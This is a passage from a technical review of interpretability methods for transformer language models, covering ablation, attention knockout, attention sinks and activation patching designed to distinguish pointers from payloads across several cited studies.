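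A smaller test on Gemma, with a different scorer and ten symptoms, gives some idea of how much chance contributes. Key and feed-forward lesions differed by 17.3 points on average, while two random lesions of the same matrix differed by 13.5. So lesion size probably doesn't explain all of the difference between attention and feed-forward damage, but the rest may be small. Roll and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of lesion apart by their symptoms. On a model not used in training, the classifiers were right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

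### Matching the size in advance

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, controlled the size of the damage from the start. They wanted to know whether the direction of a residual stream vector and its length do different jobs. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, they moved each vector $h$ by a fixed distance $\delta$, either by rescaling it or by rotating it without changing its length. The scaling factor $\alpha$ and the angle $\theta$ that produce this distance are

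$$\alpha = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad \theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\lVert h \rVert^2}\right)$$

For a vector of length 20 and a distance of 5, this means changing the length to 15 or 25, or rotating the vector by about 14 degrees.

At the same distance, rotation raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by 3.76, while rescaling raised it by only 0.70. Rescaling did more damage to subject-verb agreement, however. Accuracy fell from 89.5% in the intact model to 69.1% after rescaling, but only to 87.9% after rotation.

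Vardhan and Teja then repaired one part of the damaged run at a time with activations from an undamaged run. They repaired either the attention outputs or the outputs of LayerNorm, a step that standardises a vector's scale before the next component reads it. The figures are the share of the added loss that each repair removed:

| Repair | After rotation | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 28.4% | 15.2% |
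| LayerNorm outputs | 13.7% | 29.9% |

These percentages are shares of different totals, because rotation did about five times as much damage as rescaling. The LayerNorm repair therefore removed more loss after rotation (0.49) than after rescaling (0.20). The crossover still holds when we compare the two repairs on the same damage, with attention repair working better after rotation and LayerNorm repair working better after rescaling. Each repair leaves at least 70% of the damage in place.

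The perturbations were also equal in size only where Vardhan and Teja introduced them. By the final layer, rotation had moved the vectors 3.18 times as far as rescaling had. This could explain part of the difference in loss, but it can't explain why rotation did less harm to agreement.

The pattern doesn't carry over to other kinds of model, which is a bigger limitation. In OPT-1.3B, attention repair undid more of the damage from rescaling (34.4%) than from rotation (27.0%). In TinyLlama, small rescalings raised the loss about five times as much as rotations did.

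### What an ablation takes away

Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction mainly affects routing, meaning which tokens attend to which. Their repair doesn't establish this, because restoring a head's output restores both where the head attended and what it copied. Ablation can't separate the two either, since it removes any information in the attention weights along with any information in the values.

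Roll and colleagues came closer to separating where information flows from what is encoded, because they damaged the query and key matrices separately from the value and output matrices. Query and key lesions produced similar symptoms to each other, as did value and output lesions, although the researchers treat this grouping as speculative. Even these lesions don't fully separate the two roles. Setting the query matrix to zero makes every dot product 0, so the head averages the values from every available position. If the value matrix is zero instead, the head outputs nothing wherever it attends, so the lesion also removes the effect of its routing.

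In the study of copying, ablation can't distinguish the role of concept-copying heads from that of function-vector heads, whose outputs help specify which task the model should perform. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the function-vector heads, translation got worse, much as it did when they ablated the concept-copying heads. The two sets may overlap a little, since in each Llama model the same head ranks first in both.

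Patching showed that they do different jobs. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept-copying heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish into Italian and patched them into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7B answered with the Chinese word for "child". When they patched function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model kept the recipient's word but gave it in English. (The same kind of patch from Spanish-to-Italian into Japanese-to-Chinese did not switch the language.)

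In a grid showing how much ablating each circuit impairs each task, these two sets of heads would have similar rows, because translation needs both the word and the language. Either set could show a double dissociation with the token-copying heads. That would be evidence that the components differ, or that the tasks depend on different components, but not that either component routes or stores information.

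## Changing where attention looks and what it copies separately

To separate the effect of a head's attention pattern from the effect of its values, a researcher has to change one and hold the other at its recipient value. Suppose that between the recipient and donor runs the weight on position $j$ changes by $\Delta A_j$ and the value there changes by $\Delta v_j$. The weighted sum that enters $W_O$ then changes by

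$$\Delta r = \sum_j \Delta A_j\, v_j + \sum_j A_j\, \Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_j\, \Delta v_j$$

where $A_j$ and $v_j$ are the recipient's own weights and values. Patching only the pattern measures the first sum, and patching only the values measures the second. The third appears only when both change. In the earlier example of a head that reads "Mary" and "John", the first two sums each shift 0.8 of the output from one name to the other, and the third cancels them by shifting 1.6 back. It is therefore worth patching both parts together as well as separately.

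| Intervention | If the answer changes | If it doesn't | What else it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a value, keep the pattern | What the head copies from that position matters | The two values may be alike, or the head may barely read the position | Later layers may receive an unusual combination |
| Redirect attention, keep the values | It matters which position the head reads | Both positions may hold the same content, or later components may ignore the head | The head loses whatever it normally reads elsewhere |
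| Block attention to a position | The model relies on the head reading there | The information may travel another way | The weights on all other positions rise |
| Patch the query | The reading position holds information that affects where the head attends | The two queries may select the same position | Attention to every position |
| Patch one key | That position holds information that attracts or repels attention | Other positions' scores may matter more | The weights on all other positions |

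### Blocking a position

In attention knockout, a researcher blocks a position by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights. *WISH* (2026) derives that the lost weight goes to the remaining positions in proportion to the weights they already had, so if position $s$ had weight $A_s$, every other weight is divided by $1 - A_s$. For example, if a head has weights of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, blocking the first position changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the head's whole output now comes from two positions that together had only a tenth of the weight.

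Let $\bar{v}$ be the average of the other positions' values, weighted by the attention they receive. Blocking $s$ and setting its value to zero have different effects on the sum:

$$\Delta r_{\text{block}} = A_s(\bar{v} - v_s), \qquad \Delta r_{\text{zero}} = -A_s v_s$$

Blocking $s$ therefore has the same effect at the reading position as keeping the attention pattern and replacing the value at $s$ with the average of the other values. This removes what $s$ supplied and inserts that average, and either change could affect the answer.

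Blocking attention to a position also increases the weights on the other positions. If the blocked position had 60% of the attention, the other weights become 2.5 times as large. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) blocks a position in Llama-3.1-8B that receives 20–60% of the attention in some layers, but describes the knockout as leaving all other computation intact. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares blocking attention to the first token with zeroing that token's value in a model that controls a robot. On average, blocking disturbed the attention layers more than zeroing did, but it changed the robot's final action less from all 15 starting states.

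### What an attention sink supplies

Many heads concentrate their attention on the same position, called an attention sink, from every position in the text. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two explanations. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add may attend to a position whose value vector is close to zero. Alternatively, the sink may hold content that the head copies to every position, which the paper calls broadcasting. The attention patterns look the same in both cases.

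Fesser and colleagues first trained small models on sequences of 32 random vectors. In the null task, a single head had to leave some vectors unchanged and update others. It learned to put 99.3% of its attention on position 0 when no update was needed, and 1.2% otherwise. After multiplication by $W_O$, the value at position 0 had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary values.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to pick out one source vector and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The source's position varied between sequences, and both layers learned to attend to the source, with average attention weights of 93% and 97%. The table gives the mean squared error on each task after each intervention.

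| Intervention at the sink | Null task | Broadcast, layer 1 | Broadcast, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Insert a sink value from another sequence | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Insert an ordinary value from another sequence | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Block attention to it | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

In the null task, zeroing the sink value made no difference because the head normally copies almost nothing from position 0. The head can still pass on a large update from there, since inserting the ordinary value under the same attention pattern raised the error to 0.500 and changed the outputs mostly at positions that attend heavily to the sink. Swapping in the other sequence's sink value is a weaker control in this task, because position 0 holds the same token in every sequence and the two values are identical.

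Blocking attention to the null sink did harm even though its value wasn't needed. The head had to attend there so that it wouldn't copy anything from elsewhere.

In the broadcast task, zeroing or blocking the source did serious damage in both layers. Zeroing did more damage in layer 1, so a researcher with only these results might conclude that layer 1 carries the source vector. Fesser and colleagues tested this by moving a payload. They took the value at the donor's source position and inserted it at the recipient's source position, keeping the recipient's attention pattern. If that value carries the payload, every position should change by

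$$\Delta p = \alpha\,(x_{\text{donor}} - x_{\text{recipient}})\,R$$

where the $x$ terms are the two source vectors, $R$ is the rotation and $\alpha$ is the strength of the broadcast. They compared this prediction with the average change across positions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

The similarity was 0.944 in layer 2 and only 0.162 in layer 1. The error against the output that the donor's payload should produce fell from 1.914 to 0.230 after the swap in layer 2, but only to 1.868 after the swap in layer 1. Swapping in an ordinary donor value in layer 2 changed the output by about as much as the donor's source value did, but raised this error to 2.123. The direction of the change therefore depended on inserting the right content, but its size didn't.

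The value in layer 1 is necessary, but it is not the payload. It is unclear what it does carry. In the table, another sequence's source value was a good substitute and zero was a very poor one, so layer 1 may mainly carry something that all selected sources have in common. Because of results like these, Fesser and colleagues treat zeroing and blocking only as tests of necessity. Removing a position that receives nearly all of a head's attention can disrupt other computations that depend on that position.

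They then applied similar interventions to trained image models and found both null-like and broadcast-like sinks. Zeroing the values at null-like sinks changed little, while replacing them with ordinary values changed a lot. Zeroing the values at broadcast-like sinks had a substantial effect, but replacing them with sink values from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing them with ordinary values. The broadcast-like sinks seem to add roughly the same content whatever the image shows, so the payload transfer in the small model doesn't establish that sinks in trained image models broadcast information about a particular image.

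### Redirecting attention

A researcher can also choose which position the head attends to, instead of blocking one. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, while studying whether models can report changes to their own activations. Their prompt lists ten candidate words, each with a label. They add a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one candidate, and the model must give that candidate's label or answer "none". The text is the same wherever they add the vector.

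In each of three models, patching heads one at a time showed that one or two heads in a single layer mattered most for naming the right position. Zou and colleagues call them router heads. At the final token, these heads normally attend more to the token just after the altered candidate. The researchers added the vector at one candidate but forced the heads to put all their attention on the token after a different candidate. They didn't directly change any values.

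| Model | Names the redirected position, ordered labels | Names the redirected position, shuffled labels | Names the altered position, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 64% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 74% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 32% | 28% |

Shuffling the labels controls for a fixed link between positions and labels. With ordered labels, the fourth candidate is always "3", "D" or "four", so attention to it might trigger a memorised answer. After shuffling, its label might be "7", and the model has to give the label in the prompt. In Qwen and Llama, the answer followed the heads' attention at least as often with shuffled labels as with ordered ones.

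When the researchers redirected attention to a candidate that nobody had altered, the models often reported that candidate. The heads therefore seem to copy something that identifies a candidate, rather than evidence that it was altered. The control doesn't show whether they copy the label itself or the candidate's place in the list, which later components could use to find the label.

Putting all of a head's attention on one token is also a stronger signal than the model normally produces. Qwen's and Llama's answers matched the redirected position in 63% and 70% of trials overall, while the unmodified models' answers matched the altered position in 54% and 44%. In Gemma, the effect was weaker and depended on the labels. With ordered digits, Gemma's answers matched the altered position more often than the redirected one (47% against 36%), so other heads probably supply some of the position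 information.

Redirecting a head can also fail for reasons outside that head. Zou and colleagues found earlier "gate" heads that affect whether the model reports any position at all. When they restored 32 of these heads in Qwen to their outputs from an unaltered run, the model answered "none" in 76% of altered runs, up from 38%, even though the router heads still had outputs from altered runs. Redirecting a router head might then have no effect even though the head still routes information.

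Copying a whole attention pattern from a donor run is a gentler intervention, because the head actually produces that pattern on another prompt. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) uses this method on heads that copy whichever answer option they attend to. It moves only their attention patterns from a run without persuasion into a run with it, leaving the values unchanged. The results support the view that persuasion works largely by changing where these heads attend. The method requires prompts whose token positions correspond, because a weight on the twentieth token is useless if the relevant word is the thirtieth token in the other prompt.

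### Cutting a route in factual recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to trace how facts move through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the answer "Apple" depends on the subject (Beats Music) and the relation (ownership). They blocked the last position from attending to the subject in every head, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject cut it by 35–45%, with the largest effects in earlier layers.

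Geva and colleagues contrast this with causal tracing, which is used to find where information is located rather than where it moves. They blocked several layers at a time because information could otherwise have reached the last position before the blocked layer. Blocking several layers still leaves indirect routes open, since the subject's information can first move to another word and reach the last position from there.

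The knockout shows that the last position depends on information from the subject, which could be the answer itself or only material for finding it. To find out which, Geva and colleagues converted each attention layer's output at the last position into token scores. In 68% of prompts to GPT-2 XL, at least one layer's output ranked the model's final answer first. In those cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation. So the attention layers were selecting the answer from many associations with the subject, rather than copying an answer already chosen there.

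Some heads may store part of the fact in their weights, in addition to moving information between positions. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose value and output matrices linked the subject's tokens to the answer.

In another experiment, Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers an early version of the subject's representation, and the layers produced the answer up to 50% less often. This suggests that earlier layers must build up information about the subject before attention can extract the answer. But the swap changed the subject's keys as well as its values, so the heads may also have attended to it less. Repeating the swap with the attention pattern fixed would separate the two effects.

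### Patching queries, keys and values

Separate patches can distinguish the information an attention head copies from the information that determines where it attends. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ALBERT, a model that fills in hidden words. It used sentence pairs such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and "… wasn't available", with the pronoun hidden. The last word determines whether Paul or George fits the gap.

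The researchers swapped each head's output between the two sentences, then its query, key and value separately. For 23 of the 64 heads, swapping the output had a significant effect in at least one layer and type of position. In one head, swapping the value at the final word accounted for much of the effect in the middle layers, so this head was copying information from that word. In another head, swapping the keys at the two names in the last layer changed the answer, so information at the names' positions determined which name the gap attended to. In GPT-2's name-copying circuit, the corresponding information arrives through the query instead.

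Yamakoshi and colleagues warn that swapping one head at a time overcounts heads that work only together and misses heads that can replace each other. The same caution applies to queries and keys. The attention score depends on their product, so changing a query may have no effect unless the matching key changes too.

### Attention weight and importance

The null sink received 99% of a head's attention at some positions while supplying almost nothing. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) found a similar mismatch in a model whose weights apply to earlier layers rather than token positions. In this design, known as block attention residuals, each attention or MLP layer reads a weighted mix of earlier states instead of their plain sum. The weights are visible, but they don't reliably show how information flows.

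Javadov tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 200 prompts that listed key-value pairs and asked for one of the values. He removed one group of sources at a time, rescaled the remaining attention weights to add up to 1, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

| Source | Weight in attention layers | Cost of removal | Weight in MLP layers | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
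| Original token vectors | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Current block of layers | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |
| Last completed block | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |

In the MLP layers, the current block had more than twice the weight of the original token vectors, but removing the token vectors did five times as much damage as removing the current block. Nearly all of that damage came from the first third of the model, which an average over all layers hides. The last completed block received nearly a tenth of the weight in both kinds of layer, but removing it made almost no difference.

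The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the weights are averages at the final token on prompts the model answered correctly, whereas the ablations covered all prompts and weren't limited to that token. The model also chose the right answer from four options only 54% of the time. Javadov adds that removing a source tests whether the model relies on that pathway, and that other pathways may carry the same information.

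### Routing heads and writing heads

Attention weights can still suggest what a head does, as a study of models that take both images and text illustrates. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed such models a blue strawberry and asked either what colour it was or what colour strawberries usually are. They used patching to find a small group of heads that promoted the answer from memory. Ablating these heads switched 68–96% of answers about the usual colour to the colour in the image, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of answers about the image itself.

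To find out what these heads do, Lietzow and colleagues converted the difference between each head's outputs under the two questions into token scores. A few late heads ranked the colour in the image among the top 20 tokens in over 80% of examples, so the researchers called them writing heads. Most of the other heads almost never did this. Many of them came earlier, and the researchers called those earlier heads routing heads because they believed these heads redirect information before the writing heads produce the answer.

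The evidence for writing is more direct than the evidence for routing. A head may encode "answer from memory" in a form that token scores don't reveal, and later components could use that signal without changing where they attend. Confirming the routing label would require patching an early head and checking whether the late heads then read something different.

The attention patterns also differ between models. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads gave the image 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention when the question was about the image. In PaliGemma, they gave it 50–90% under both questions, and the average difference was close to zero. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that PaliGemma's heads attend to the same places under both questions, but that the information there differs. However, they added up attention over the whole image, which could hide a shift between parts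 of it. Patching PaliGemma's values with the pattern fixed, and then the reverse, would test this. If they are right, the first patch should change the answer and the second should have very little effect.

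## Choosing prompts that tell a pointer from its payload

A researcher who knows which head to examine can patch its attention pattern and values separately. Many searches start without that knowledge, by patching something like the residual stream at the final token, which mixes the outputs of many heads and has no pattern or values of its own. The choice of prompts can still distinguish a pointer from a payload. With a suitable donor prompt, the model gives one answer if the patch moved a payload, another if it moved a pointer, and its original answer if it moved neither.

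### Three outcomes from one patch

Suppose the recipient prompt lists the items $m_1, \ldots, m_n$ and asks for the one at position $p$, while the donor lists $m'_1, \ldots, m'_n$ and asks for the one at position $p'$. After a patch, the possible answers are

$$\text{no effect: } m_p \qquad \text{pointer moved: } m_{p'} \qquad \text{payload moved: } m'_{p'}$$

The multiple-choice question about the brown box followed this design, with D, B and Q as the three answers. But it is easy to pick a donor prompt that spoils the design. Suppose the recipient prompt lists beer and coffee, in that order, and asks for the second.

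| Donor | No effect | Pointer moved | Payload moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, water; asks for the first | coffee | beer | tea |
| Beer, coffee; asks for the first | coffee | beer | beer |
| Water, tea; asks for the second | coffee | coffee | tea |
| Coffee, beer; asks for the first | coffee | beer | coffee |

Only the donor that begins with tea leads to a different answer for a pointer, a payload and no effect. If the donor lists the same drinks in the same order as the recipient, a pointer and a payload would produce the same word. If the donor asks for the same position as the recipient, it can't reveal a pointer, because moving "second" into a prompt that already asks for the second drink changes nothing. The donor that lists coffee first has the same answer as the recipient, so it can't reveal a payload, but a switch to "beer" would be good evidence of a pointer.

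A patch can also break the model. A model that has lost its pointer may pick an item from the list at random, which would match the pointer prediction half the time with two items and a quarter of the time with four. It would hardly ever produce a word that the recipient doesn't contain. A 40% match with the payload prediction is therefore much stronger evidence than a 40% match with the pointer prediction.

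*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, counts a mechanism as present only if its effect exceeds 40%, because random answers succeed 25% of the time in its four-panel tests. In the pointer test at the colon before the answer, the effect was 84% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 80% in Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 30.5% in Gemma-3-12B. Idefics3-8B reached 38.5%, which is below the cutoff but may still be better than chance.

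### A double dissociation of roles

A researcher who patches two locations many times can count how often each outcome occurs. Here is an invented result:

| Location patched | Pointer's answer | Payload's answer | Original or other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 3% | 12% |
| B | 4% | 90% | 6% |

A scores higher than B in the pointer column and lower in the payload column, so this is a double dissociation with a crossover. B can't just be a stronger version of A, because a stronger "first" signal would still select a drink from the recipient.

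Ablation might not show any dissociation here. If the model uses the pointer at A to fetch the payload that it later holds at B, removing either one prevents the model from producing the answer, so the two locations would look equally necessary at any severity of ablation. Patching can distinguish the two locations because the columns of its table are two ways for one answer to change, rather than two tasks as in neuropsychology.

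The low figures in the table are harder to interpret than the high ones. The model gives only one answer per run, so if a patch moves both a pointer and a payload, the answer can reflect only one of them. B may still contain an old pointer that the model no longer uses.

### Coffee, tea and beer

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) applied this design to stories about what characters believe. In the recipient story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other does. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". The donor story puts Carla and the cup first and uses new drinks, so the answer to the same question is "tea".

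In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the final token, a colon, with the donor prompt's, one layer at a time. Patching any layer from 34 to 52 consistently made the model answer "beer", which is not the right answer to either prompt. Patching after layer 56 gave "tea". The state in layers 34 to 52 must have carried something like "the first drink", which refers to tea in the donor prompt and beer in the recipient. By layer 56, the model had used it to retrieve the word.

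The result also narrows down what the pointer could be. If the final token had held the name "Carla" or the word "cup", the answer would have remained "coffee", because Carla's cup contains coffee in the recipient prompt too.

Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a lookback. Early in the text, the model creates reference information, such as "second character", and copies it to two places. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token beside the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, where the model will use the payload. The pointer shapes an attention head's query and the address shapes a matching key, so the head attends to the earlier token and copies its payload.

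In the coffee story, this happens twice:

1. The question about Carla and the cup produces a pointer meaning "second character, second container". It matches an address at the word "coffee", where the model has also stored "second drink". The model copies "second drink" to the final token.
2. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer. It matches another address at "coffee", and the model copies the word itself.

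"Second drink" is the payload of one lookback and the pointer of the next, so its label has to include the step as well as the location.

Each experiment used 80 pairs of prompts, limited to ones that the model answers correctly. Patching after layer 56 produced the donor's answer in all 80. If the true rate were only 95%, 80 out of 80 would happen less than 2% of the time, so chance is not much of a concern. A bigger concern is that all the stories of this type follow one template and vary only the names, containers and drinks.

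The recipient prompt also mentions only two drinks, so anything that made the model less likely to answer "coffee" might have produced "beer". That wouldn't easily explain why the effect is so consistent in one range of layers and why the answer changes to "tea" in another. Prakash and colleagues also found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three characters and three drinks.

They then tried BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. In one example, the recipient prompt mentioned both almond milk and oat milk, and its answer was "almond milk". The donor's answer was "thrilling plot". Patching layers 33 to 51 made the model answer "oat milk", and patching after layer 59 made it answer "thrilling plot". These layers were nearly the same as in the simpler stories, but the pointer occupied a different subspace.

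### Changing the address

If pointers have to match addresses, moving the addresses should redirect the model too. To test this, Prakash and colleagues used a donor prompt with the recipient's story but its two sentences in the opposite order. They copied the donor's states at "beer" and "coffee" onto the same words in the recipient, so a patch that moved only words would not have changed the answer. In layers 33 to 38, the patch nevertheless switched the model's answer to "beer". The address for the second character and container had moved to that word, and the unchanged pointer in the question now matched it there.

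Patching further upstream can change both the pointer and the address, with no visible effect. When the researchers replaced the states at the characters' names and the containers, from which the model makes both copies, the answer mostly stayed the same. The changes cancelled out, as changing the query and exchanging the values did in the small example of Mary and John. The answer switched to "beer" only when the researchers also froze the states at the two drinks, which kept the old addresses while the pointer changed. This effect appeared in layers 20 to 34.

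A mismatch can also hide a lookback. Some of the stories add that one character can see what the other does. Replacing the states of the sentences about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing the states of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Patching both sets of tokens together worked from layer 10 onwards, including layers 24 to 31, where neither patch worked alone. In those layers, each patch probably supplied only one half of a pair that had to match. A researcher who had patched only one set at a time might have concluded that the information vanished there. Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what payload this lookback fetches, because their stories had only two characters.

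### More than one kind of pointer

A pointer can hold something other than a position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses prompts in which three kinds of pointer would lead to different answers. In the recipient prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The donor's answer is "pie", and Ann is second in its list.

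| What the patch moves to the final token | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The position, "second" | jam |
| The name in the question, "Ann" | ale |
| A direct pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

The direct pointer is not redundant, because attention runs only backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so it can't store anything about tea at Tim's name. To answer "Who loves tea?", it therefore can't search for a name labelled with "tea". Instead, it can use "tea" to fetch a pointer back to "Tim", then follow that pointer to the name.

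These prompts leave one ambiguity, because "pie" would also be the answer if the patch had moved the word itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues resolved it by changing the donor's answer to "cod", which doesn't occur in the recipient. A pointer to "cod" has nothing to point to there, but the word itself can still come out as the answer. A good donor's answer should therefore be absent from the whole recipient, not merely different from the other two predicted answers. In Gemma 2 2B, patching the last layer before retrieval did not produce the donor's new answer, while patching one layer later did. Without the second result, the first could be explained by the model suppressing any word absent from the prompt.

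The mixture of pointers changes with the length of the list. In lists of 20 groups, position accounted for nearly all of the behaviour when it pointed to the beginning or end, but for only about 20% in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the predicted one, which suggests that the position is blurred rather than missing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried to predict the probability the model gives each item. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from a formula with all three pointers had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 obtained by giving every item the same probability.

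Positional pointers are therefore easiest to find in stories with two or three drinks. In a longer list, a researcher who looked only for "jam" could easily miss that the model was using a different pointer.

### Crossing names with positions in GPT-2

Three years before the belief study, Wang and colleagues used crossed donors on the Mary-and-John task. In their GPT-2 small circuit, the name-copying heads give the right name, "Mary", an average of 59% of their attention at the final position. Calculations from the heads' weights suggest that they copy whatever name they attend to. In these calculations, the attended name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of samples for each head, compared with under 20% for an average head.

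Four earlier heads write into the name-copying heads' queries, and they attend mostly to the second "John". Wang and colleagues call them S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for the sentence's subject (John). When the researchers used path patching to replace only what these four heads write into the queries, the name-copying heads attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

The S-Inhibition heads might steer the later heads away from a particular name or from a particular position in the sentence. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues built six donor datasets that crossed the identity of the repeated name with its position. They patched all four heads at once and let the rest of the model recompute. In the examples below, the recipient prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a positive logit difference means that the model gives "Mary"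 a higher logit than "John".

| Donor | Repeated name | Position of its first mention | Measured | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, John gave | Same | Same | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna and Tom, Tom gave | Unrelated | Same | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary, Mary gave | Other name | Same | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary, John gave | Same | Opposite | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Tom and Anna, Tom gave | Unrelated | Opposite | −1.96 | −2.31 |
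| Mary and John, Mary gave | Other name | Opposite | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The fitted values come from Wang and colleagues' formula

$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{name}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the same position and −1 for the opposite one, and $S_{\text{name}}$ is 1 for the same name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. All six measured values lie above the formula, by between 0.14 and 0.45. Adding a constant of about 0.28 would bring every error below 0.2.

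Otherwise, the effects of the two signals are close to additive. Reversing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, whichever name the donor repeats. Mueller and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own prompts, without the unrelated names, and got weights of 2.005 for position and 0.768 for the name, with a constant of only 0.048.

The donor with Tom first and Anna second is the most informative. It mentions neither John nor Mary, so it can't supply either name, yet patching from it makes the model prefer "John" to "Mary". "John" is neither the donor's answer ("Anna") nor the recipient's. The position signal alone has directed the name-copying heads to the wrong position, much as the pointer in the belief study made the model answer "beer". The evidence is less complete here, because the logit difference compares only John and Mary and doesn't show whether "Anna" also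 became more likely.

The S-Inhibition heads encode two facts, neither of which is the payload, "Mary". The identity signal is information about a word, as a payload would be, but the later heads use it to determine where not to attend.

Wang and colleagues traced the position signal to earlier heads at the second "John". Patching these heads from donor prompts with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. When the donor prompts repeated a different name in the same position, the drop was under 8% as large. So the earlier heads supply the name's position but almost no information about which name it is.

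"Position" probably means the distance between the two mentions of John rather than the distance from the start of the text. Patching from donors with longer openings but the same distance between the mentions barely changed the logit difference (3.57, compared with 3.56 without patching). In general, a pointer's position may be measured from a different starting point than the researcher assumes, so a donor that shifts the text may change the pointer by accident.

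The payload half of the table remains untested for this circuit. A researcher could test it by patching the name-copying heads from the unrelated-name donors and counting how often the model answers "Anna". Ablating those heads would be less useful because backup heads take over the copying.

### Moving letters and contents separately

In multiple-choice questions, an option's letter and its content are another pair of variables that can be changed independently. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes on school science questions to predict the right option from the residual stream after the last option. Then they shuffled the letters but kept the contents in order, so the first option might be labeled C.

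| Where the probe reads | Position of the right content | Letter to output |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option, middle layers | Accurate | Poor |
| Just before the answer, late layers | Poor | Accurate |

This is a double dissociation in what a probe can read. It fits a two-stage process in which the model first selects an option and later finds its letter. Patching supported only part of that account. When Wong and colleagues replaced only the subspace that the probes read, the effect was almost zero at the line break and large at the opening bracket right before the answer. Probes can read the position of the right content early, but the patch doesn't show that the model uses it from that place and in that form.

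In their other experiment, the researchers patched the line break after each option, using either the whole vector or a single direction that predicts whether the option is correct. Suppose the donor prompt lists "(A) white" and "(B) grey", and white is right. One kind of recipient prompt swaps the letters of these two options, and another swaps their contents. In both, the right answer is B, and the score measures how much patching restores the donor's answer, A. The researchers inserted each state after the recipient option with either the same content (white to white) or the same letter (A to A).

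| Exchanged in the recipient | Options matched by | Llama, one direction | Llama, whole vector | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Content | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters | Letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Contents | Content | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Contents | Letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The single direction works only when Wong and colleagues match options by letter, and they infer that it is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that the direction marks an option as correct and holds no letter. If so, matching by content gives the white option a mark it already has, so nothing should change. Matching by letter moves the mark to the grey option, which carries the letter A, and the model then outputs A. The scores near zero would then come from a donor and recipient that don't differ in what is being moved,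 like the donor that asked for the same position in the table of drinks.

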